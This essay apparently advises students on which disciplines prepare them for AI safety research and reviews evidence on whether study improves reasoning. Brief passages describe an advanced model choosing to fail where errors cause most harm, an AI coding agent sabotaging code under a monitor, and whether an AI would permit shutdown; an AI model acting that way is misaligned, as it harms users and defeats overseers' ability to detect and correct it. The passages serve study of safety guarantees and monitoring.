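# Which academic disciplines are useful training for researchers on transformative AI

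## Kinds of research on transformative AI and what a discipline can contribute

Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers who want its arrival to go well mostly work in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI. A large part of that field is AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Both are young, and students usually come to them with a degree in another subject. Since about 2012, people who advise these students have disagreed over which subject that should be. Some recommend philosophy or probability theory, some recommend mathematics or physics, and some say all of these take time away from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data.

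The question arose among people around LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and making better decisions, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013), a non-profit that worked on the theory of safe AI. Many of them thought that academic philosophers asked the right questions but used poor methods. In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, Muehlhauser (2011) wrote that many important problems are fundamentally philosophical, but that anyone who hopes to solve them will learn more from mathematics and science than from philosophy. Muehlhauser, who went on to run MIRI, and his colleague Louie Helm later published lists of what to study instead.

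Funders now look beyond computer science. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, received more than 800 applications for its first round of alignment grants. The 60 projects it chose, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI says it does not expect progress from one discipline alone, but the grants are too recent for their results to test that expectation.

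### Four kinds of work

How useful a discipline is depends on the work a person wants to do. Empirical researchers train, test or take apart AI models. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who hold one of the UK AISI grants, study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. This matters because a model can do well in training and then act unsafely in a different setting, as UK AISI points out in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. Researchers now need to run it on models of a meaningful size and find out whether its predictability lets them steer training towards solutions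 that behave well.

Mathematical theory aims at proofs, but the alignment team at UK AISI gives a reason why ordinary proofs may not be enough. Suppose a developer can prove that a model fails on at most one question in a thousand. In standard learning theory, the mathematics of how programs generalise from examples, researchers assume that these failures are spread at random among the questions. Over a million questions, they would expect at most about a thousand errors, few of them on anything important. But a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose to fail in the few cases where errors do the most harm. The proof would still be correct, but it would not protect anyone from those errors. Theorists need to find a guarantee that limits the harm even if the model chooses where to fail. UK AISI expects such guarantees to form one part of the case for a system's safety, alongside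 testing, and it runs experiments to check that the theory applies to real models.

Conceptual research proceeds mainly by argument and definition, because no experiment can yet settle its questions. Muehlhauser (2011) gives the example of how to make a superintelligent machine keep its goals through millions of changes to its own program. Before anyone can prove a theorem about this, someone has to define "the same goals" for a program that has rewritten itself and may now represent the world in different terms. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) distinguishes conceptual from mathematical work by its output. Mathematicians produce a theorem or a new framework, while conceptual researchers use mathematics as one good tool for checking whether they have solved the problem. He asks for extremely good judgement from people who lead either kind of work,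 since a theorist who goes wrong gets little real-world feedback to correct the mistake. Much of this part of his guide comes from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah.

Forecasting and governance concern the society around the models. A forecaster might estimate the probability that transformative AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s. In governance, the economists Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT), also funded by UK AISI, use mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to study what rules should surround AI systems already in use. One of their questions is about memory. A developer can build an AI system to remember its past dealings or deliberately forget them, an option no employer has with human staff, and the choice may change how the system behaves.

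The boundaries between these kinds of research are loose (Bergemann and Morris also do mathematics), but the kinds differ in how many jobs they offer and at what level. *AI safety technical research*, a review by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry the research out. Theory has fewer posts than empirical work, especially for contributors. In May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation that offered contributor posts in theory, the Alignment Research Center. 80,000 Hours later added some work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and thought that most such posts were probably in academia. These counts are several years old, but if the pattern still holds, a student who trains only for theory jobs outside universities will often have to compete for a post as a lead without having worked as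 a contributor first.

### The ladder of skills

Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sorted the technical jobs by the skills they need. Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, lists four sets of skills, and the organisers of the 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, a reading course, put Gleave's list at the head of their material on careers. (The document bears a date of July 2020, but it mentions Anthropic, a company founded in 2021, so he must have edited it later.)

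| Skill set | What it consists of | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Software engineering | Infrastructure, building the environments in which models run | Research engineers, to some extent |
| B. Machine-learning implementation | Turning a research idea into a working model | Research engineers above all; deep-learning researchers |
| C. Research direction | Having good ideas, designing experiments | Deep-learning researchers; most other machine-learning researchers |
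| D. Theory | Building good abstractions, mathematical reasoning | Learning theorists; MIRI's work on ideal agents |

Deep learning, in the table, is machine learning with large neural networks, the technique behind current AI models.

The letters give a rough order for learning these skills. A good software engineer can typically learn B, though the different style of work takes getting used to. C and D take much longer, and Gleave thinks that people learn them by working with experienced researchers, in a PhD programme or an industrial laboratory. But a researcher can learn D without first learning A, B and C. A theorist may rely almost wholly on D, and an engineer may do valuable work for years without any of it. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* sets out a strict sequence of numbered levels, in which the learner joins an introductory reading group on AI safety, decides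 whether to go on with engineering, theory or policy, and then learns to program in Python at Level 2.

Gleave presents all this as personal opinion and reports no measurements. His view of the lower half has some support from an employer. Rogers-Smith quotes a view from Anthropic that a long history of writing code is the hard part, and that the company can teach machine learning to people who have it. The evidence for the upper half is mostly the impressions of people who took the PhD route themselves. Most of the industrial groups Gleave spoke to slightly preferred more researchers over more engineers but would take a great engineer before an average researcher, so a student has reason not to treat D as the top and A as the bottom.

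### What the disciplines are

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and justified belief, and formal epistemologists pursue it using mathematics and logic. For example, they might use probability theory to explain how scientific reasoning works (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Formal Epistemology*, 2015). Many of their questions are old, such as what separates science from pseudoscience. Much of their work concerns how to represent belief. *Formal Representations of Belief* (2008), in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of Sophia, who simply believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, but also believes it at least twice as strongly as she believes that tomorrow will be sunny there. A degree of belief expressed as a probability is called a credence.

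Bayesian reasoning means holding degrees of belief, or credences, and revising them on evidence by a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes. A doctor who sees a positive test becomes more confident that the patient is ill; how much more depends on how common the illness is and on how often healthy people test positive. Talbott (2001), in *Bayesian epistemology*, identifies two main features of the philosophical version: a formal apparatus for reasoning from evidence, and a practical test of whether a set of beliefs is self-defeating. Philosophers usually explain the test with bets. Someone who is 60% sure of rain and also 60% sure of no rain should, by her own estimates, be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60 pence for another worth £1 if it does not. If she buys both, she loses 20 pence whether or not it rains.

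Causal inference is a set of methods for working out what an action would change, rather than only which things occur together. Suppose a language model gives worse answers whenever a certain signal inside it is strong. The signal may cause the worse answers, or hard questions may cause both. A researcher can switch the signal off and check whether the answers improve. Setting a variable this way, instead of only observing it, is called an intervention. When researchers can't intervene, the methods help them work out what they can conclude from observation, and under which assumptions. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists all teach the subject. Muehlhauser, a critic of philosophy departments, grants that the computer scientist Judea Pearl built his work on causality on earlier accounts by philosophers.

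Academic philosophers study knowledge, mind, morality, causation and other subjects, mostly by argument and by analyzing concepts. They often test general claims against their intuitions about particular cases, and they read the history of their subject more than scientists read theirs. Muehlhauser objected to both habits. But academic philosophy also includes formal epistemology, and a student could spend a term on proofs about probability or on Kant. Advice to study or avoid philosophy is therefore of little use unless it specifies which courses.

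On Gleave's list, philosophy and formal epistemology are mainly relevant to D, and causal inference is relevant to designing experiments in C. None of them covers much of A or B, so a philosophy graduate who wants to do empirical research still has to learn Python, basic linear algebra, calculus and probability, and how to build a deep-learning model. Rogers-Smith recommends the same preparation to everyone who wants to do empirical research. 80,000 Hours adds that the mathematics generally matters much less than programming and practical machine learning.

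### Four ways a degree can help

Researchers may directly use what they learned in their degree. Developers train current models partly on the judgements of people who compare the models' outputs. In *Cognitive Science*, another part of UK AISI's agenda, the institute asks how to design this process when the judges have limited attention and systematic biases. A psychologist who has studied those biases can start on the problem at once. UK AISI also asks theorists how an AI with limited computing power would behave. Much of game theory assumes players without such limits, so economists who study how people decide with limited powers of calculation may be able to help.

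A degree may also teach habits of reasoning that help with problems unlike any in the course. Philosophy teachers, for example, hope their students will notice a missing premise in any argument, including one about AI. Psychologists call this transfer. The claim that a degree produces transfer is much stronger than the claim that it teaches its own subject, and testing it requires experiments.

Graduates may also do well because of a selection effect, meaning that they were already good at research when they applied, whatever their programme then taught them. Gleave tells applicants that they are extremely unlikely to enter a top-five doctoral programme without at least one publication, and that their research record largely determines their chances before they write the application. A programme that admits people on their research record will turn out good researchers even if it teaches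 them little.

A discipline can also provide access to people and jobs. Gleave thinks much of the value of a PhD comes from conversations with fellow students. He says it is hard to keep up with fast-moving areas by relying on published papers, and that prestige still seems to matter in university hiring. He even suggests spending an extra year or two on research experience to get into a top group. On this view, a department's reputation may matter more than its subject.

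Advisers often argue for one of these benefits and conclude in favour of another. In a passage that Rogers-Smith reproduces, Shah observes that the people who choose and lead research projects mostly have PhDs, and he thinks this is because doctoral students learn research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. But DeepMind at that time required a PhD for Research Scientists, the role in which it explicitly expected people to lead projects, so the pattern would have appeared there even if the degree had taught nothing. Shah notes that other organisations had no such rule and that their project leads mostly had PhDs anyway. The formal requirement therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, but doctoral programmes may also select people who were already likely to lead projects. By Rogers-Smith's rough estimate, an applicant to a top-20 programme already needed a first-author workshop paper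 and a place as about third author on a major conference paper. People who manage that as undergraduates would probably lead projects more often than their classmates with or without a PhD.

Shah may still be right about the teaching. He also says he could name ten people without PhDs who led research and clearly deserved funding, and that several of them might do much better work in five years if they took the degree. A proper test of the claim would compare students admitted to a programme with equally good applicants who were narrowly rejected. Even that comparison would not separate the effect of what the students learned from the effect of whom they met.

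If a student benefits from a course mainly through its teaching, the supervisor and the subject matter most. If the benefit comes from access, a strong group in a neighbouring subject may be better than a weak one in the ideal subject. Selection by itself gives the student only a credential. The choice between direct knowledge and general habits also depends on when one expects transformative AI to arrive. Gleave argues that if it comes soon, it will probably resemble current systems, so expertise in current machine learning is very useful, but that if most of AI's impact is further off, it is more important to become a generally competent researcher.

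## Whether studying a discipline improves reasoning in general

A student who takes up philosophy or statistics to reason better in general is counting on transfer, which means that skills learned in one subject carry over to others. People have long believed in transfer. Plato wanted the leading men of the state to study arithmetic because he thought it made even slow people quicker, and European schools later taught Latin and Greek partly to train the mind. In the early 20th century psychologists turned against the idea. Edward Thorndike found that people who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved very little at rectangles of another size and shape. He concluded that training the mind means developing "thousands of particular independent capacities". Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, recount this history and argue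 that psychologists gave up on transfer after testing only a small set of rules.

A subject can seem to improve general ability when it really just attracts stronger students. In 1982 an article in *The New York Times* urged schools to teach Latin and Greek because pupils who had studied them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. But pupils who take Latin are probably stronger before they start, and the schools that offer it are probably stronger too. The most reliable way to separate the effect of the teaching from these differences is to assign people to the training at random.

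### Statistics and everyday problems

The law of large numbers is, roughly, the rule that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it came from. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people this rule in about 25 minutes and then tested whether they used it. In one problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. Someone who applies the rule will notice that Keith has seen only a handful of plays.

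In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 347 adults and high-school students from suburban New Jersey, in small groups, to one of five conditions. Some read an explanation of the rule and watched an experimenter draw samples of gumballs from an urn. Some read three worked examples, some did both, and some read little more than a one-sentence definition. A control group had no training. The control group gave statistical answers 42% of the time, and people who saw only the definition did hardly better (44%), so a reminder that statistics might be relevant was not enough. The explanation or the examples alone raised the share to about 55%, and the two together raised it to 64%. The share of statistical answers that used the rule correctly was also higher after the full training, at 71% compared with 54% in the control group.

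The worked examples all concerned objectively measurable things, such as sports results, but people improved about as much on problems about personal impressions, such as which college a student would like. A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, produced the same pattern whichever kind of example the researchers used. People also didn't start applying the rule everywhere. In seven of the problems, it was a mistake to complain that the sample was too small. Training made no clear difference on four of them. On the other three, about 16% of the trained people made the mistake, compared with about 10% of the untrained.

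In both experiments people took the test straight after the lesson, with the rule fresh in their minds. To avoid this, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 male students who were taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and said they were surveying opinions on sport. They called a random half in the first week of term and the rest in the last week. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A statistician would answer that a player usually needs some luck as well as talent to win the award, and the luck seldom lasts. In the first week 16% of the students gave an answer like this, and in the last week 37% did. On a similar question about batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%. The course had no effect on answers to two other questions, and the researchers could not explain why.

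The telephone survey is good evidence that an ordinary course can change how people think outside the classroom. Still, more than 60% of the students who had taken a whole term of statistics missed the statistical explanation of the rookie's decline. The researchers also had no comparison group outside the course, so other classes may have contributed to the gain. They chose problems that some untrained people already solve, and warned that brief training might not help with harder ones.

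Comparisons without random assignment give much larger differences. Fong and colleagues also asked why a traveller who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5% of undergraduates with no statistics course gave a statistical reason, compared with 80% of the technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had PhDs. The researchers acknowledged that the scientists probably differed from the undergraduates in ability and other training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to statistics courses.

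Later work also gives reason not to assume that a laboratory effect will appear in a real course. Psychologists had found that people reason better about a certain type of probability problem when its format is changed. Kaplan and Du tried this with students in a statistics classroom, and the change made no difference. Their result concerns how to present a problem, not transfer.

### What graduate students learn to do

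If statistics helps, other disciplines might teach other kinds of reasoning. In 1983, Lehman and colleagues tested nearly 400 new graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and they retested 206 of them two years later. Some of the questions were about statistics and research methods in everyday life. In one, a mayor defends his police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The best objection offered is that crime fell by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size.

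Psychology students improved most on these questions. Their average gain was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual gains (calculated from the reported test statistic), a large effect. Medical students gained about a third of a standard deviation on the same measure. Law and chemistry students did not improve significantly.

The researchers also tested reasoning about statements of the form "if p, then q". In the best-known puzzle of this kind, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the task is to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is to turn over the A and the 7, but few people get this right. Law, medical and psychology students improved on "if p, then q" problems by between a third and a half of a standard deviation, while chemistry students again did not.

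Lehman and colleagues doubt that formal logic explains much of the improvement. Lawyers constantly ask whether someone has broken a rule, and to check this they must look at the same cases a logician would. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues in which an entire course in logic did not improve people's performance on the card problem, but a short lesson about obligations did. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to study logic mainly to reason better about other things.

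The students had chosen their own subjects, so selection could account for some of the differences. This is less likely because, among those who took the test twice, the four groups had started with similar scores on the statistical questions. Familiarity with the test does not explain the gains either, since a separate group of medical students took it twice, about six weeks apart, and their scores did not rise. The chemistry result is the weakest because only 18 of the 31 new chemists were still enrolled two years later, and a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

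Partly for this reason, the researchers ran a smaller version at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with psychologists and chemists only. They compared first-year students with third-year students, who were different people, and adjusted for scores on the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. The psychologists at first seemed to have gained less than those at Michigan. The researchers then separated students in social, personality, developmental and clinical psychology from those in experimental and physiological fields:

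| UCLA students | Number (first year, third year) | Correct on statistics and methods | Correct on "if p, then q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-science psychology | 17, 15 | 40.5% → 64.2% | 32.7% → 51.6% |
| Natural-science psychology | 8, 9 | 47.4% → 36.1% | 53.3% → 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 31, 25 | 29.0% → 33.8% | 39.3% → 31.3% |

None of the declines is statistically significant, and the groups are very small. The researchers also made the split after seeing the overall result, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. But the pattern fits their explanation. Social psychologists study human behaviour, where one cause is hard to separate from another, and chemistry students seldom have to separate causes in this way in the early years of their degree.

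On this evidence, students get better at the particular kinds of reasoning that their department makes them practise, and can apply them to questions about police chiefs and baseball players, but they don't get better at every kind of reasoning. Scores on a general verbal test rose slightly, and by about the same amount, in all four subjects. Chemistry is as rigorous as psychology, so rigour alone does not seem to explain the improvement. A student who wants to become good at judging noisy experiments should look for a programme where people do it every week. The result should also be discounted a little because two of the three researchers were psychologists, and they tested the methods that psychologists teach. However, they discussed many of their questions with outside statisticians and epistemologists, who overwhelmingly agreed with their answers.

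### Probability training in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting provides a cleaner test, because researchers can assign training at random and check the forecasts against what happened. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events abroad. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) reports their results from the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a short training in probability, which taught them, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened in the past. The trained forecasters were more accurate than the untrained ones.

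The tournament's measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an election will take place on time, and it does. Her score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. She also gives a 30% chance to a ceasefire that never comes, and scores (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09. Her average is 0.065. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (The tournament added up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these numbers but leaves percentage comparisons unchanged.)

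In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues followed the training through all four years. It took less than an hour, and the trained forecasters' Brier scores were between 6% and 11% better than those of the control group. A forecaster who gives 55% to each of a series of events that all happen scores about 0.20, and she would improve that score by 10% if she said about 57% instead. A forecaster who had said 80% would have to say 81%. The difference is too small to notice on a single question, but it is worth an hour of training for someone who makes hundreds of forecasts.

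The design deals with selection better than any study of a whole degree could. Its weakness for a student choosing a discipline is that the forecasters practised forecasting and were then tested on it. Some of the training even covered politics, including how to think about powerful people and the institutions around them. So the tournaments are strong evidence that people can learn to forecast, but they don't show whether better forecasters also design better experiments. The training also combined many pieces of advice, and Chang and colleagues could not tell which had helped. Practice and cognitive ability each improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

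### Philosophy, selection and bias

Philosophers do well on tests of reflection. In a typical question, 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the test-taker has to say how long 100 machines need to make 100. Many people first think of 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes. In *Philosophical Temperament*, Livengood, Sytsma and colleagues (2010) studied more than 4,000 philosophers and non-philosophers and found that the philosophers were significantly more reflective than others with the same level of education. The researchers did not follow anyone over time, so they left open whether philosophy teaches people to reflect or attracts people who already do, and they called for a longitudinal study.

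Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez have since looked at both possibilities. In an earlier project, they gave a version of the reflection test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, who already scored far above the population average. Some of that gap may exist because college students in general score higher than other people, but one week of philosophy is very unlikely to have produced it.

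Prinzing and Vazquez's larger study, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), has records from 649,511 American students at 804 colleges, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. It again found a selection effect. A student whose verbal SAT score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy, while mathematics scores did not predict the choice. These results give little support to Muehlhauser's claim that a curriculum of Plato and Kant filters for inexact thinkers.

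To estimate the effect of the teaching, the researchers used the students' scores from before college. Some students had taken the GRE or the LSAT, the law-school entrance test, near the end of their degree. Prinzing and Vazquez compared philosophy majors with other majors after a statistical adjustment for SAT scores. The idea is that family income, schooling and earlier ability will mostly have had their effect by the time a student takes the SAT, so the adjustment should remove much of their influence even if nobody has measured them separately. Philosophy majors still did better:

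| Measure | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal (out of 800) | 573 | 540 | 0.48 |
| LSAT (out of 180) | 157 | 155 | 0.35 |
| Self-reported habits of mind | | | 0.24 |
| Self-reported openness to other views | | | 0.21 |

The researchers adjusted the two self-reports for the same students' first-year answers. Philosophy ranked first of 57 majors on the verbal GRE and on the LSAT. It ranked 30th on the quantitative GRE, where its majors did not differ significantly from other students. A student who needs mathematical reasoning for theoretical work on AI therefore can't expect to get it from a philosophy degree unless she chooses mathematical courses.

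Some of philosophy students' verbal and logical advantage might be due to selection rather than teaching, if only the best of them take the GRE or LSAT. In that case, high SAT scores should predict taking these tests more strongly among philosophy students than among others, but Prinzing and Vazquez found that they did not. A second method, which also accounts for parents' education, income and political views, gave almost the same results. Farieta and Delprato (2024), the only other researchers they know of who have applied such methods to philosophy, found that it improved critical reading among trainee teachers in Colombia.

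But the adjustment relies on the SAT. Prinzing and Vazquez point out that the test has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may have been better at logic before they enrolled. A single test score is also a noisy measure of ability. Among students with the same score, those who choose philosophy may be better with words than the score indicates, and some of the 33 GRE points would then come from selection. In a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Does Studying Philosophy Make Better Thinkers?* (2024), Prinzing says that one would expect philosophy students to improve at logic because they take logic classes. The LSAT mainly tests logic, so the LSAT gain may involve little transfer beyond what the students had studied.

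The self-reports are harder to interpret. For the habits-of-mind scale in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, students reported how often in the past year they had done things like support their opinions with a logical argument. Philosophy students may do this more often, or they may have learned to value it and so report doing it more.

An experiment on professional philosophers suggests that training can leave some biases untouched. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics moral puzzles. One involved a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that is certain to save 200 of them over a gamble, but to prefer the gamble when the same certain outcome is described as 400 deaths. Other puzzles were "trolley problems", in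 which saving several people from a runaway trolley means that one other person dies. The researchers varied the wording or order of the cases at random, and this swayed philosophers as much as the other academics. Making people pause to consider other ways of describing the case did not help, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues did no better.

This doesn't contradict the American data, because students taking the LSAT know they must look for a right answer, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had to notice unprompted that a change of wording was influencing them. All the participants were academics, so the experiment can't show whether academics in general resist such effects better than other people do, and it covered only a few kinds of moral case. Still, much conceptual research resembles the participants' task more than the LSAT, since the researcher has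 to judge an unfamiliar case without being warned that its description may mislead.

### Rationality workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that grew out of the LessWrong community, tries to teach general reasoning directly. Its workshops last a few days and teach techniques for making plans, noticing one's own errors and acting on decisions. The center surveyed participants before their workshop and again about a year later, and published the results in 2015. On average, participants reported improvements in several areas, including life satisfaction.

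The study had no control group, which is a serious problem for a workshop that people choose to attend. Many people sign up for such a course when they are unhappy with how things are going, and people at a low point often recover within a year whatever they do. Others may be about to change jobs or finish a degree. Participants who found the workshop useless may also have been less willing to fill in a second survey. So the center could show that its participants changed, but not how much they would have changed without the workshop. It could have learned this by accepting more applicants than it had room for, randomly choosing who attended first, and surveying everyone before the rest attended. Organizers of AI safety courses who judge them by what alumni go on to do face the same difficulty.

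The answers were also self-reports, mostly about the participants' own lives and characters. Someone can become happier and more organised without getting better at weighing evidence. A test like the forecasting tournaments, which compare predictions with what happened, would give better evidence of improved reasoning.

### The missing measurement

None of these researchers measured the quality of anyone's research on AI. In most of the tests, people spent a few minutes on a question that someone else had stated clearly, and even the forecasters usually learned within months whether they had been right. An alignment researcher may spend a year on a question that turns out to be the wrong one, and colleagues may still disagree afterwards about whether the year was wasted. To measure a discipline's effect on such work, someone would have to assign similar students to different courses and have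 experienced researchers judge their later papers without knowing who took which course. This would be slow and expensive, but the organizers of short courses could try it on a small scale.

A student has to judge how closely her future work resembles what the studies tested. Someone who runs experiments on AI models will often have to ask whether a higher score is due to luck or to some other difference between the models, and psychology students learned to ask the same question about police chiefs. These results are much weaker evidence that studying a discipline improves a researcher's judgement about which problems to work on.

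## How much formal epistemology and Bayesian reasoning to learn

Anyone who does research on AI will find the basics of Bayesian reasoning useful, and they take a week or two to learn. Researchers who test AI models need perhaps a term of statistics as well. A year or more of formal epistemology makes sense mainly for people who plan to work on the theory of ideal agents. These are rough estimates based on what each kind of work requires, because nobody seems to have measured how long students take. Several critics think Bayesian reasoning is a poor model of good thinking, but most of their objections don't count against learning the basics.

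### What students learn

The subject starts with Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H), the prior, is a person's credence in a hypothesis H before she sees some evidence E. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. From these and the overall probability of the evidence, she can calculate the posterior, P(H | E), which is the credence she should have in the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

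Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write code and a monitor to flag possible sabotage. One change in 1,000 contains sabotage. The monitor flags 95% of the sabotaged changes, but also 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 changes, it flags 95 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 95 of the 2,093 flagged changes, or 4.5%, contain sabotage.

Quick updates are easier with odds. The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999, and a flag is 47.5 times as likely for a sabotaged change as for a harmless one (95% ÷ 2%), so the odds become 47.5 to 999. If a different monitor with the same error rates also flags the change, and the two err independently, the probability of sabotage rises to 69%. Running the same monitor twice would add much less, because it would probably repeat any mistake. Beginners who multiply the odds for each flag without checking that the errors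 are independent become far too confident.

Philosophers call a trap like the earlier one with the rain tickets a Dutch book. A similar argument covers changes of mind. Say Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model will fail a safety test, and an 80% chance that the developer will delay the release if it does. She should therefore move to 80% if she learns that the model has failed, but she plans to move only to 60%. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her these bets:

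- She pays 80p for a ticket worth £1 if the developer delays, and gets her money back if the model passes.
- If the model fails, she sells the bookmaker an identical ticket for 60p.
- She wins 10p if the model fails and loses 10p if it passes.

Ana considers each bet fair when she makes it. If the model fails, the two tickets cancel out and leave her 20p down, and she wins 10p on the last bet. If the model passes, she gets her 80p back and loses 10p on the last bet. Either way she is 10p worse off.

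Real people can refuse to bet, but the argument still shows that Ana's credences are inconsistent with her plan for revising them. It doesn't show that 80% was a sensible credence to start with. Someone who is 99% sure that the Earth is flat can avoid every Dutch book as long as their credences and their plan for revising them are consistent.

The other classic result concerns decisions. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

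- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, she finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

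Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet their four axioms acts as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For example, suppose a student prefers a place on a doctoral programme to a job she has been offered, and prefers the job to having neither. We can give the programme a utility of 1 and having neither a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the job and a gamble with a 70% chance of the programme and a 30% chance of neither, the job has a utility of 0.7. She should then give up the job for an 80% chance of the programme, but not for a 60% chance. Her utilities come from her preferences, so the theorem can't settle what she ought to want. Decision theorists have used results of this kind to study whether an AI system would let people shut it down.

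### A week, a term and a year

After a week of study, a student can state her credences as numbers, start from how often similar things have happened, use odds to update on a new result, and keep score of her forecasts. The forecasters in the tournaments described earlier improved after less than an hour of training, so a short course is worth taking even for someone who studies the subject no further.

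A week of study may also be enough to help with some scientific arguments. *Rethinking the Scientific Method* (Hart and Franks, 2026) introduces Bayesian epistemology to scientists. Hart and Franks think scientists often disagree about how to interpret evidence rather than about the data. A student who knows Bayes' theorem can ask whether a colleague started from a different prior or found the result less surprising, which matters because the two disagreements call for different experiments.

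In a term, a researcher could learn to build statistical models with several unknown quantities, compute the posterior by simulation, and check how much the answer depends on the prior. Learning to follow the proofs in current work on ideal reasoning would take longer, because it requires probability theory at the level of a mathematics degree, mathematical logic, and some computability and complexity theory. Those courses would take about a year for someone with a good mathematical background, and longer for others.

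### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that a model had finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be quite different from the observed 30%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p over n trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and the 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10) = 0.145, so the interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%.

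The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve, but ten results are not many. A Bayesian can instead start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, which here is Beta(4, 8). Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves an interval from 10.9% to 61.0%.

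The two methods differ most when every attempt fails. The table also includes the Wilson interval, a method from 1927 that involves no prior:

| Result | Normal approximation | Bayesian, uniform prior | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.9% to 61.0% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0.2% to 28.5% | 0% to 27.8% |

When p is 0, the formula for the standard error gives 0, so the normal interval has no width at all. Anyone who took it at face value would conclude that the model can never complete the attack. But a model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. For the top of the Bayesian interval to fall below 5%, the model would have to fail 71 times without a single success. (The Bayesian interval starts slightly above zero only because the method cuts off both ends. An interval made of the most probable values would run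 from 0% to 23.8%.)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They knew the true success rate for each set, so they could count how often an interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals contained it close to the stated percentage of the time at every size. The main test gave the Bayesian method an advantage that the Wilson interval didn't have, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. They also ran versions with other distributions.

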